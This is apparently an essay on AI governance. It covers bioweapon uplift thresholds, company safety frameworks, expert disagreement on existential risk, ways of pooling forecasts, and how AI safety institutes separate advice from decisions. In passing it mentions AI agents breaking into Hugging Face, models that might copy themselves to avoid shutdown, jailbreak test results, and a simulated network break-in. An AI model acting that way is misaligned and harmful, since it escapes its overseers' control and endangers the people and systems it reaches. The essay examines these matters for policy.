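| Who gets help | Chance of success without the model | With the model | Gain in percentage points | Attempts a year | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | 30% | 40% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Science graduate | 1% | 5% | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| Person with no training | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.49 | 1,000 | 4.9 |

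The expert team gains the most in percentage points, while the person with no training becomes 50 times more likely to succeed. The number of extra attacks depends heavily on how many people of each kind would try, and biologists cannot learn that from a laboratory test. Expert teams might also make something far deadlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both define their lower level by people with some technical background, which is reasonable. But a society that feared well-funded terrorist groups more than lone attackers might choose differently.

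Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Suppose each year's model adds one percentage point to a novice's chance of success, and a gain of three points counts as significant. Comparing each model with the one before would never show a significant gain, but comparing it with the 2021 baseline would show one in the third year. The fixed baseline is stricter in this case, but it eventually counts help that anyone can get elsewhere as uplift from new models.

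The choice of test matters too. OpenAI mostly uses automated tests, which it treats as proxies, and may follow them with expert reviews or laboratory studies. A trial with people would be more direct, but small trials are inconclusive. Suppose 5 of 50 novices complete a harmless stand-in task without the model and 10 of another 50 complete it with the model. The gain is 10 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 24. With 1,000 people in each group, the range would narrow to between 7 and 13 points, but few organisations could run a trial of that size.

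Someone has to decide what to do with the inconclusive result, which again means weighing the two kinds of error. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, written by scientists from several countries, puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their models will not cross a line. By that standard, the smaller trial would count against the model. OpenAI took a similar approach when it tightened controls on Astra before it was sure of the result. A company that waited for proof of uplift would release the same model without extra safeguards.

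The companies also judge changes to their own wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to describe its threshold for novel weapons as help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer definition requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific and so easier to test. But a model that cut a competent team's work from three years to one might have met the old description, and would not meet the new one if the team still needed its own specialists. An outside body could at least have asked about such cases before the change took effect.

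### When a rival crosses the line first

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse each company's model. OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of them and the rival's stop 90 per cent. OpenAI could then cut its figure to 91 per cent, which would let 90 people a year through instead of 10. Little changes if the extra 80 would have got the same help from the rival, but if half of them would have given up, 40 more people a year get dangerous help. OpenAI would be estimating how many would have given up while losing customers to the rival.

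The clause is understandable, since a company may achieve little by keeping expensive safeguards that its rivals lack. The public announcement also gives critics something to challenge. But under the clause, the least careful company determines how much protection everyone gets. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and this judgement does not require the same announcement.

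States once had a similar arrangement for chemical weapons. Many joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use in war, but reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, states promised "never under any circumstances" to use them and allowed no reservations to the treaty's articles. Governments could make the ban absolute partly because they also agreed on inspections. An AI company cannot inspect its competitors, so it has less reason to make an unconditional promise.

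### Who should draw the line and who should operate it

Once someone has set a red line, there is a strong case for letting experts judge whether a model has crossed it. A parliamentary committee could not judge whether Astra's attack on a browser met a technical definition, and a minister who wanted a popular product on sale would have a conflict of interest. Test results also arrive faster than legislatures meet, and publishing some of them would help attackers. These arguments support using expert testers, but not testers who work for the company that wants to sell the model.

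The wording, however, decides many cases before testing starts. In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. As Nolan reports, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. In the framework's table, "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards. Careful readers could disagree about what this means, and no test of the model would settle it. Only OpenAI could rule on the question, whereas a court could have done so if the rule had been a law.

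Red lines are arguably the AI rules that most need political authorization. A company that fails to meet a capability threshold can build better safeguards and try again. A red line denies everyone the benefits, including patients the model might have saved, and the public can reasonably expect people they can vote out to make that choice. Legislators are also well placed to make it, because a few prohibitions need less technical detail and less frequent revision than a set of test scores. Even OpenAI's leaders partly agree. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they think society should decide how far AI surpasses human intelligence, though they leave open how to enforce such limits and what role governments would have.

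One objection is that rights exist partly to protect minorities from majorities, so a majority vote is an odd foundation for them. Democracies usually answer this by putting rights in constitutions and treaties, which need broader agreement than an ordinary law. The objection supports a more demanding political procedure, but it doesn't give experts a better claim to say what people's rights are.

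A more practical problem is that a dangerous capability may appear before any legislature has discussed it. Experts could impose a temporary ban, which elected politicians would have to confirm. This suits rules of thumb particularly well, because experts can tell when their tests have become good enough to make the ban unnecessary. They have no comparable way to tell when a ban protecting a right has outlived its purpose, so only the legislature should be able to lift that kind of ban.

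## When the experts disagree deeply

Letting experts judge whether a model has crossed a line works if most of them would reach the same answer, but they would not do so on the largest risks from AI. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0 per cent and Hinton at about 50 per cent. Bengio has spoken of a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Step 2 of the delegation argument holds that experts choose the means better than politicians do, but when experts disagree this much, a body that wants to follow them must first decide which ones to follow.

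### What the experts disagree about

Experts may disagree about a probability while agreeing on how to calculate it. Two engineers who use the same model of a cooling pump may expect different failure rates because they have seen different records. More data will bring their estimates closer, and an expert body is good at collecting data, so delegation can settle their dispute.

Disagreement about which model or analogy applies is harder to resolve. Someone who compares advanced AI with electricity expects gradual change and time to adapt, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among other large mammals expects much worse. An expert body can work through both comparisons and publish the results, but records of past technologies do not show how much weight each deserves.

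Experts may also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some researchers think a careful theoretical argument is enough to expect danger, while others want to see a system do something dangerous first. Relying on theory will produce more false alarms, while waiting for demonstrations will produce more late warnings. This is another case of inductive risk, so a regulator that chooses its own standard of evidence also chooses which of these mistakes the public will suffer more often.

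Two experts may agree that the risk is 0.5 per cent and still disagree about whether to halt the model, because one cares more about the medicines it might help to find. Delegating the decision to experts can settle this disagreement only by giving one side's values the force of law.

### Two attempts to argue the gap away

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then joined mixed teams and forecast again. The institute gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Because nobody can soon check a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded people who correctly predicted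 what other participants would say.

According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since the risk of an embarrassing result was remote. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

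The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, while specialists had given 8.6 per cent. The specialists were closer on that question, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-range accuracy had no measurable link with their views on risks by 2100. A regulator therefore can't yet use track records to decide whose long-range estimate to adopt. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that forecasting tournaments suit these long-range questions badly because feedback comes so slowly.

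In April and May 2023 the institute tried again in a more intensive format, with 11 sceptics (mostly superforecasters) and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

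The dispute was hardly about whether powerful AI is coming, because both groups gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group reasoned from what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. They said they would change their minds if, for example, independent testers found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. (The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, though it is not the test they named.)

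Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together, but the answer to one of the best would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Most of this disagreement is therefore about models and evidence, and an expert body could not expect to resolve it in time to regulate.

### Where the experts are closer

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the survey of May and June 2026, in which the median expert put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Events will soon show how fast progress is, but for now the question is open. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts,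 describes it as plausible that progress will stall, continue at its current pace or speed up sharply by 2030, and makes no policy recommendations.

There is much less disagreement about smaller disasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does \$100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. A legislature concerned about 50 deaths, as California's is, can therefore rely on fairly broad agreement that the danger is real, but one concerned about extinction can't.

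Such comparisons depend heavily on how experts define catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. That sounds far more alarming than the panel's figures, but these experts counted a financial loss of \$100 billion as a catastrophe.

### How an average becomes a rule

Suppose the law forbids any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five experts estimate one model's chance at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 20 per cent. The regulator has to combine these estimates into one.

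| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.1 per cent | Halt the model |
| Median | 0.5 per cent | Allow it |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 per cent | Allow it |

The mean makes sense if one of the five is right and nobody knows which. It gives great influence to the most worried expert, since anyone on a panel of five who says more than 5 per cent can push the mean over the limit alone. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together:

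$$(0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 5 \times 20)^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

The geometric mean makes more sense if all five experts have partial knowledge of the same risk and tend to be wrong by multiples, such as ten times too high or too low. But it gives the least worried expert great influence, because a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. The median ignores how far out the extremes are, which helps if they are mistakes but is dangerous if one of them is right.

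The choice of average matters just as much for real forecasts. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's estimates of AI extinction into yearly risks and leaves out seven forecasts of exactly zero. The mean is 0.12 per cent, the median 0.013 per cent and the geometric mean 0.0055 per cent. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1 per cent) a year, only a regulator using the mean would order a halt.

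The choice of experts can change the result, just as the choice of average can. Suppose the regulator has room for only three of the five. By every averaging method, the three least worried experts give a result below 1 per cent and the three most worried give one above it. Of the ten possible panels, nine would halt the model using the mean and three using the median.

Real panels lean one way or the other too. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI extinction is common, compared with only 9 per cent of its superforecasters. A panel of ordinary machine-learning researchers might lean the other way. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts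 who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Either way, a minister could appoint the panel that suited her and truthfully say that she had asked the experts.

Choosing experts by a test of skill would not remove the problem. If the regulator listened only to the specialists who had best predicted other participants' forecasts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 would fall from 3 to 0.24 per cent. But that group had only five specialists, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to predicting catastrophes.

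Nuclear regulators had the same problem with earthquakes. Two American studies pooled experts' judgements about how strongly the ground might shake, and their average results differed significantly. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* records the conclusions of an official working group, which found that one input, apparently a single expert's model, dominated some of one study's results. The group advised against using those results to set design standards. The NRC and two partners then sponsored a structured procedure for consulting experts, published in 1997, with four levels of increasing cost and complexity. Such a procedure can stop one expert from accidentally deciding the result, but somebody still has to choose how strong an earthquake a plant must withstand.

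### The reactor study and its critics

The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which concluded that the risk from American reactors was very low and smaller than most other risks people face. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the government's director of regulation, told Rasmussen that the regulatory staff substantially agreed.

In 1978 an outside group reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues). Its members included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and Herbert Kouts, who had run the government's reactor safety research. The group commended the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. According to an NRC account, it also found that the study team had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms.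 The chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group was sure only that the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

In January 1979 the NRC disowned the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk "as reliable", according to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

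The nuclear industry's supporters thought the reviewers had gone too far. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, so reactors were safer than it claimed. Yet it also concludes that the study's error bars were 13 times too small. People who disagreed about how dangerous reactors were could therefore agree that the study had been too confident. (*WASH-1400* (1981) cites an industry report that was less critical, finding the error bounds "perhaps understated".)

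This history supports step 4 of the delegation argument, since outsiders got an expert body to withdraw a number without an order from a minister. The NRC could withdraw the number and still license plants, because its engineering rules did not depend on it. An AI regulator that based its limits on a single risk estimate would have no other basis for them if reviewers discredited the estimate. The method survived, and the NRC now uses such estimates alongside engineering judgement.

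### Delegating anyway and publishing dissent

A legislature could still give the decision to an expert body and require it to publish dissenting opinions, the full range of estimates, and its reasons for choosing its experts and its method of averaging. This would reduce blind deference, because citizens could see which experts shared their outlook. Reviewers would also have material to examine, as Lewis's group did.

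Published dissent is most useful when experts disagree about probabilities, because the body can change its rule if the dissenter turns out to be right. It does less for people whose values the decision went against, since the body will still have allowed or forbidden the model. But it also lets a developer who wants a halt overturned quote the least worried expert in court.

### Acting on precaution

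Governments at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit adopted a version of the precautionary principle under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. It cites Bengio's 20 per cent, an estimate of 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Precaution can make sense even if these people are wrong. But the survey implies that most respondents put the chance below 10 per cent, so someone has to decide how many worried experts are enough to justify precaution.

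The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution forbids everything, because doing nothing has risks too. Halting AI development, for example, may delay a treatment that patients need. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), answered by limiting precaution to cases that meet three conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. AI plausibly meets the first two. The third depends on people's values, and a patient waiting for that treatment would probably judge it differently from a healthy person.

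### Choosing a policy that most estimates support

Researchers have developed ways to decide without first agreeing on a probability. If, in the five-expert example, a catastrophe would cost \$1,000 billion and halting the model would give up benefits worth \$10 billion, halting is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1 per cent, which matches the limit. A third option is a staged release with safeguards that cost \$2 billion and remove 95 per cent of the risk. The table gives the expected loss in billions of dollars.

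| Expert's estimate | Release freely | Release in stages | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 per cent | 5 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 50 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 20 per cent | 200 | 12 | 10 |
| Largest regret | 190 | 2 | 9.9 |

An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option under the same estimate. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged release. It would be the first or second choice of all five experts, so they could agree on the policy without agreeing on the risk. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply a similar idea to long-term policy. They use computers to compare options across a very large number of possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most.

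People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on its priority. In the tournament, specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra \$10,000 among existential risks.

The method's result still depends on its inputs. If the safeguards remove only 90 per cent of the risk, the largest regret from a staged release rises to 12 and the rule selects a halt. If the regulator then drops the most worried expert from the panel, the rule selects a staged release again. The method also needs a middle option, and a developer can remove that option by publishing the model's weights.

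### Returning the choice to elected politicians

Legislators who take back the decision face the same five estimates and understand them less well. They can also pick experts who suit them, and their voters may be less cautious than the specialists. On the institute's 2026 panel, members of the public put the chance of the smaller AI disaster at 35 per cent, while the median expert put it at 62 per cent.

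Legislators do have the authority to decide how to treat uncertainty. In the Kalkar case, Germany's Constitutional Court held that where uncertainty is unavoidable, political responsibility lies with the legislature and the government, not with judges. Parliament could exercise this authority without voting on each model, by writing into law how the expert body must handle disagreement. For example, the law could require a halt whenever at least two of five experts put the risk above 1 per cent. That rule would halt the model in the example, but no single expert could trigger a halt. Parliament would decide how to weigh false alarms against missed disasters before anyone knew which company's model was at stake, much as the 1983 American committee wanted agencies to fix their assumptions in advance.

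The government of the day could easily defeat such a rule by picking the five experts itself. So the law would also have to say how the body chooses them, perhaps by drawing names at random from a pool that includes both safety researchers and sceptics. The law could set a review for 2030, when the next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves and legislators will know how fast AI has progressed.

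## Where AI safety institutes and scientific panels draw the line between advice and decision

Most public bodies that study AI risk say they provide evidence or advice and leave decisions to governments. If that is accurate, few of the democratic objections to delegation apply to them. *Rethinking the science-policy nexus* (2005) describes two popular pictures of this relationship. In one, politicians are on top and experts are "on tap". In the other, powerless scientists speak truth to power. In both, scientists supply facts and somebody else decides. People who have studied scientific advice closely find the division much less clear.

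### How scientists and officials draw the line

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) looked at how scientists describe science in public and what they gain by it. He called this boundary work. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted public money for research and competed with the Church and engineers for the public's respect. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as pure theory when he contrasted it with engineering, since engineers had built steam engines with little help from scientists. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, because science is all of these things.

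In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that university research was basic knowledge, contributed very little to Soviet weapons, and should stay free of controls. The panel also argued that this research was essential to American technology and hinted that it needed more money. Both claims can be true, but the panel sharply separated basic from applied science to argue against controls, then blurred the distinction to argue for funding. Gieryn added that such a line also protects scientists from blame for what others do with their results, and an AI institute gets the same protection when it says it only measures what models can do.

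Sheila Jasanoff studied the committees that advise American regulators in *The Fifth Branch: Science Advisers as Policymakers* (1990). In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff sums up the book as showing that the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy, which nobody fixes beforehand. One of her cases concerned Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it as a likely cause of cancer. The agency's scientific advisers judged the animal studies too weak, so the agency dropped the ban and asked for new studies. In 1989, after new results, it moved to ban Alar again. Formally the advisers had only commented on the quality of the studies, but their standard of proof kept the chemical legal in the meantime.

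In a paper on cancer-causing substances, Jasanoff found that scientists, officials and interest groups all make claims about where science ends and policy begins in order to claim the right to interpret the science. They therefore have reason to dispute labels such as "risk assessment" and "risk management", because classing a question as assessment hands it to scientists.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described roles that an expert adviser can choose. An arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers, an advocate argues for one option, and an honest broker sets out a range of options so that others can choose. His main worry was "stealth" advocacy, in which a scientist argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He thought an arbiter was enough where people share an aim and the facts are fairly certain. Frontier AI meets neither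 condition, so on his account it needs honest brokers, and he thought committees with varied members usually filled that role better than single experts.

### The climate panel's rule

AI bodies have mostly borrowed their rule from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988. Its reports may be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. Its authors follow this rule largely by making conditional statements. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments undertook to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they asked the IPCC what that would involve. It answered in 2018 that in scenarios with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted 2050 as their target. The scientists could be this specific without prescribing policy because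 politicians had already chosen the goal. Governments have agreed on no comparable figure for AI, so scientists who follow the same rule have no agreed goal on which to base such statements.

The rule separating advice from decisions can also fail. In 1995 economists working on an IPCC report gave deaths in poor countries a much lower monetary value than deaths in rich ones, because people in poor countries could pay less to avoid danger. Delegates from developing countries objected, and the summary stated that there was no consensus on how to value lives. The delegates had this influence because governments approve the summary line by line. This approval exposed a value judgement inside an economic estimate, but it also lets governments remove findings that embarrass them, as in 2014, when they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

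### Four bodies that say they do not decide

| Body | Task | Who chooses the experts | What it declines to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on general-purpose AI | Britain chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and some 30 governments nominate advisers | Recommend policies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced models and study safeguards | The science ministry, which it belongs to | Regulate, or certify a model as safe |
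| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models and develop voluntary standards | The Commerce Department, which it belongs to | Make binding rules |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Set rules, enforce standards, prescribe policy or cover military AI |

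The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its most influential choice is probably the phrase "evidence dilemma", which means that governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may act too late. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio co-chairs, cites the International AI Safety Report for the phrase in its *Preliminary Report*. The UN panel's executive summary gives only one side of the dilemma, the danger that evidence will come too late. A minister who hears the same warning from both bodies might take it for two independent findings.

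What the UK institute chooses to publish matters as much as its tests. In May 2024 it reported that five publicly available models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Withholding the names may have helped keep companies cooperative, and the institute depended on them for access to unreleased models. But without the names, customers could not avoid the weakest model, and legislators could not ask its maker to explain.

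The American center, part of a standards agency that does not regulate, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. That is a legitimate thing to measure, though an evaluator might equally have asked how often American models repeat American official positions. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. (The next section covers OpenAI's proposal for the center.)

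The UN panel has the most explicit rule. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs as needed. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not need governments to approve its text, and the United Nations' *FAQ* says its findings are not subject to UN review. This gives the panel more freedom, but governments may find it easier to ignore a text they have not negotiated.

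The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nonetheless makes some recommendations in passing. Its first report says that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments and developers. The panel may have an interest in a larger UN role, since the UN created it and the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether it continues, but its opinion could still be correct.

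A more technical passage of the report, which could have larger effects, holds that evaluations must cover the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not the model alone. There are good scientific reasons for this, since an AI agent with internet access can do things that the bare model can't. But the EU, California and New York all attach their compute thresholds to models. Legislators who accepted the panel's view would have to reconsider whom those laws cover and when.

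The EU's scientific panel has a little more power. The European Commission selects its independent experts, who may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or deserves the stricter duties for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then demand information, test the model and eventually restrict or recall it, but it does not have to. Legally the alert is only advice, but a Commission that ignored one would have a lot to explain after an accident, so the experts' decision to send it has real influence.

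### Governments move the line

The British government announced in November 2023 that its new AI Safety Institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament had never passed a law to create the institute, so he did not need a vote to change it.

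Lutnick went further in June 2025, when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration directed the center to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and the center did so.

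Experts disagree about whether a theoretical argument is enough evidence of danger. The word "demonstrable" in Lutnick's instruction favoured those who want a demonstration first.

Both changes nevertheless have a fair democratic defence. Ministers who answer to a legislature or a president publicly chose which dangers a government body should study, and a later government can choose differently. The problem arises when a politician later says that nobody has found evidence of a danger that the government told its testers not to study.

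States likewise limited the UN panel's remit by excluding military AI. The panel has had to interpret that exclusion, and its report treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its remit to the extent that it concerns the military domain. A government's own weapons programme would presumably be excluded, even if it were more dangerous than any terrorist group's.

The United States has since objected to the panel itself. The Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the vote to appoint its members in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel has no power to dictate anything,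 so her objection makes sense only if assessing a technology is already a step towards governing it, which is roughly what Jasanoff found.

### Evaluators move the line

Evaluators make similar choices on a smaller scale without announcing them. Suppose an institute tests whether a model can carry out a five-stage attack to break into a simulated company network. In 20 attempts, the model completes the whole attack once and gets through at least four stages six times.

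| What the institute reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete break-ins | 5 per cent of attempts |
| At least four of the five stages | 30 per cent of attempts |
| Chance that an attacker with 50 tries breaks in at least once | 92 per cent |

The last figure is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, which assumes that the true success rate is 5 per cent, that each try is independent and that nobody notices the failures. All three figures come from the same data. If a company has promised extra safeguards once its model "can" break into a network, the figure the institute chooses to headline may decide whether the promise applies. That choice involves inductive risk, as the choice of a compute threshold does. Testers also decide how much time and which tools to give the model, and whether to switch off its safeguards. Each of these decisions can change the result more than a year of progress in the models.

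The UN panel faced a similar choice about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the panel's first brief, explains that the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable either. This careful position still places the burden of proof on those who think the systems are safe. Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

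Audiences simplify the assessment further, as when the dpa-AFX headline *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* presented it as a demand. The article reported that the UN Secretary-General endorsed the brief the same day and welcomed the 22 leaders' statement on a possible new institution.

### Whether to keep the line

The case for a clear line is partly about trust. Politicians can't shift responsibility for a policy onto scientists if everyone knows that scientists did not choose it, and scientists keep their credibility if they don't use it to win political arguments. Bengio made a version of this point when he separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he warned that "someone else can also shout very loudly". At the same event Joëlle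 Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that investing in fear was not helpful. Her employer has an interest in that view. The view may still be right, but readers have some protection if members must report evidence and not their preferences.

A body without power also gets access that a regulator might not. The UN panel has American, Chinese, Russian and Iranian members, and Russia and China voted to appoint them. They probably would not have done so if the panel could forbid a model. States accept the IAEA's inspectors partly for the same reason. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists must be free from political influence to produce credible ones. He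 thinks institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance these needs.

Critics answer that the line between advice and decision hides decisions that experts make. Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026), argues that the EU's AI Act leaves much of the question of acceptable risk to expert processes, which present ethical choices as technical compliance. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* reports that more than half the members of the joint committee writing standards for the act represent corporate interests. A committee that claims to supply only technical detail is open to Richardson's complaint about agencies, which weakens step 4 of the delegation argument. Lemos and Kirchhoff, in *Boundary Organizations*, add that a hard boundary protected science from fraud but worked less well once scientists began helping to design solutions. These critics want experts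 to state their value assumptions openly.

Openness also has limits and risks. No evaluator can list every assumption, and publishing some details would help attackers. A minister who dislikes an institute's stated values can replace its staff, though presenting themselves as technical bodies did not protect the British and American institutes in 2025.

The two sides are partly talking about different lines. A sharp legal line around who may bind a company or a state is worth keeping because it lets rivals share a panel. The scientists' work may still involve value judgements, and an institute can admit this without gaining any power. In the network test, it could publish all three figures with a sentence on the kind of attacker each one assumes. A legislature could then say which attacker it worries about, giving the institute the "if" that the IPCC got from the Paris Agreement.

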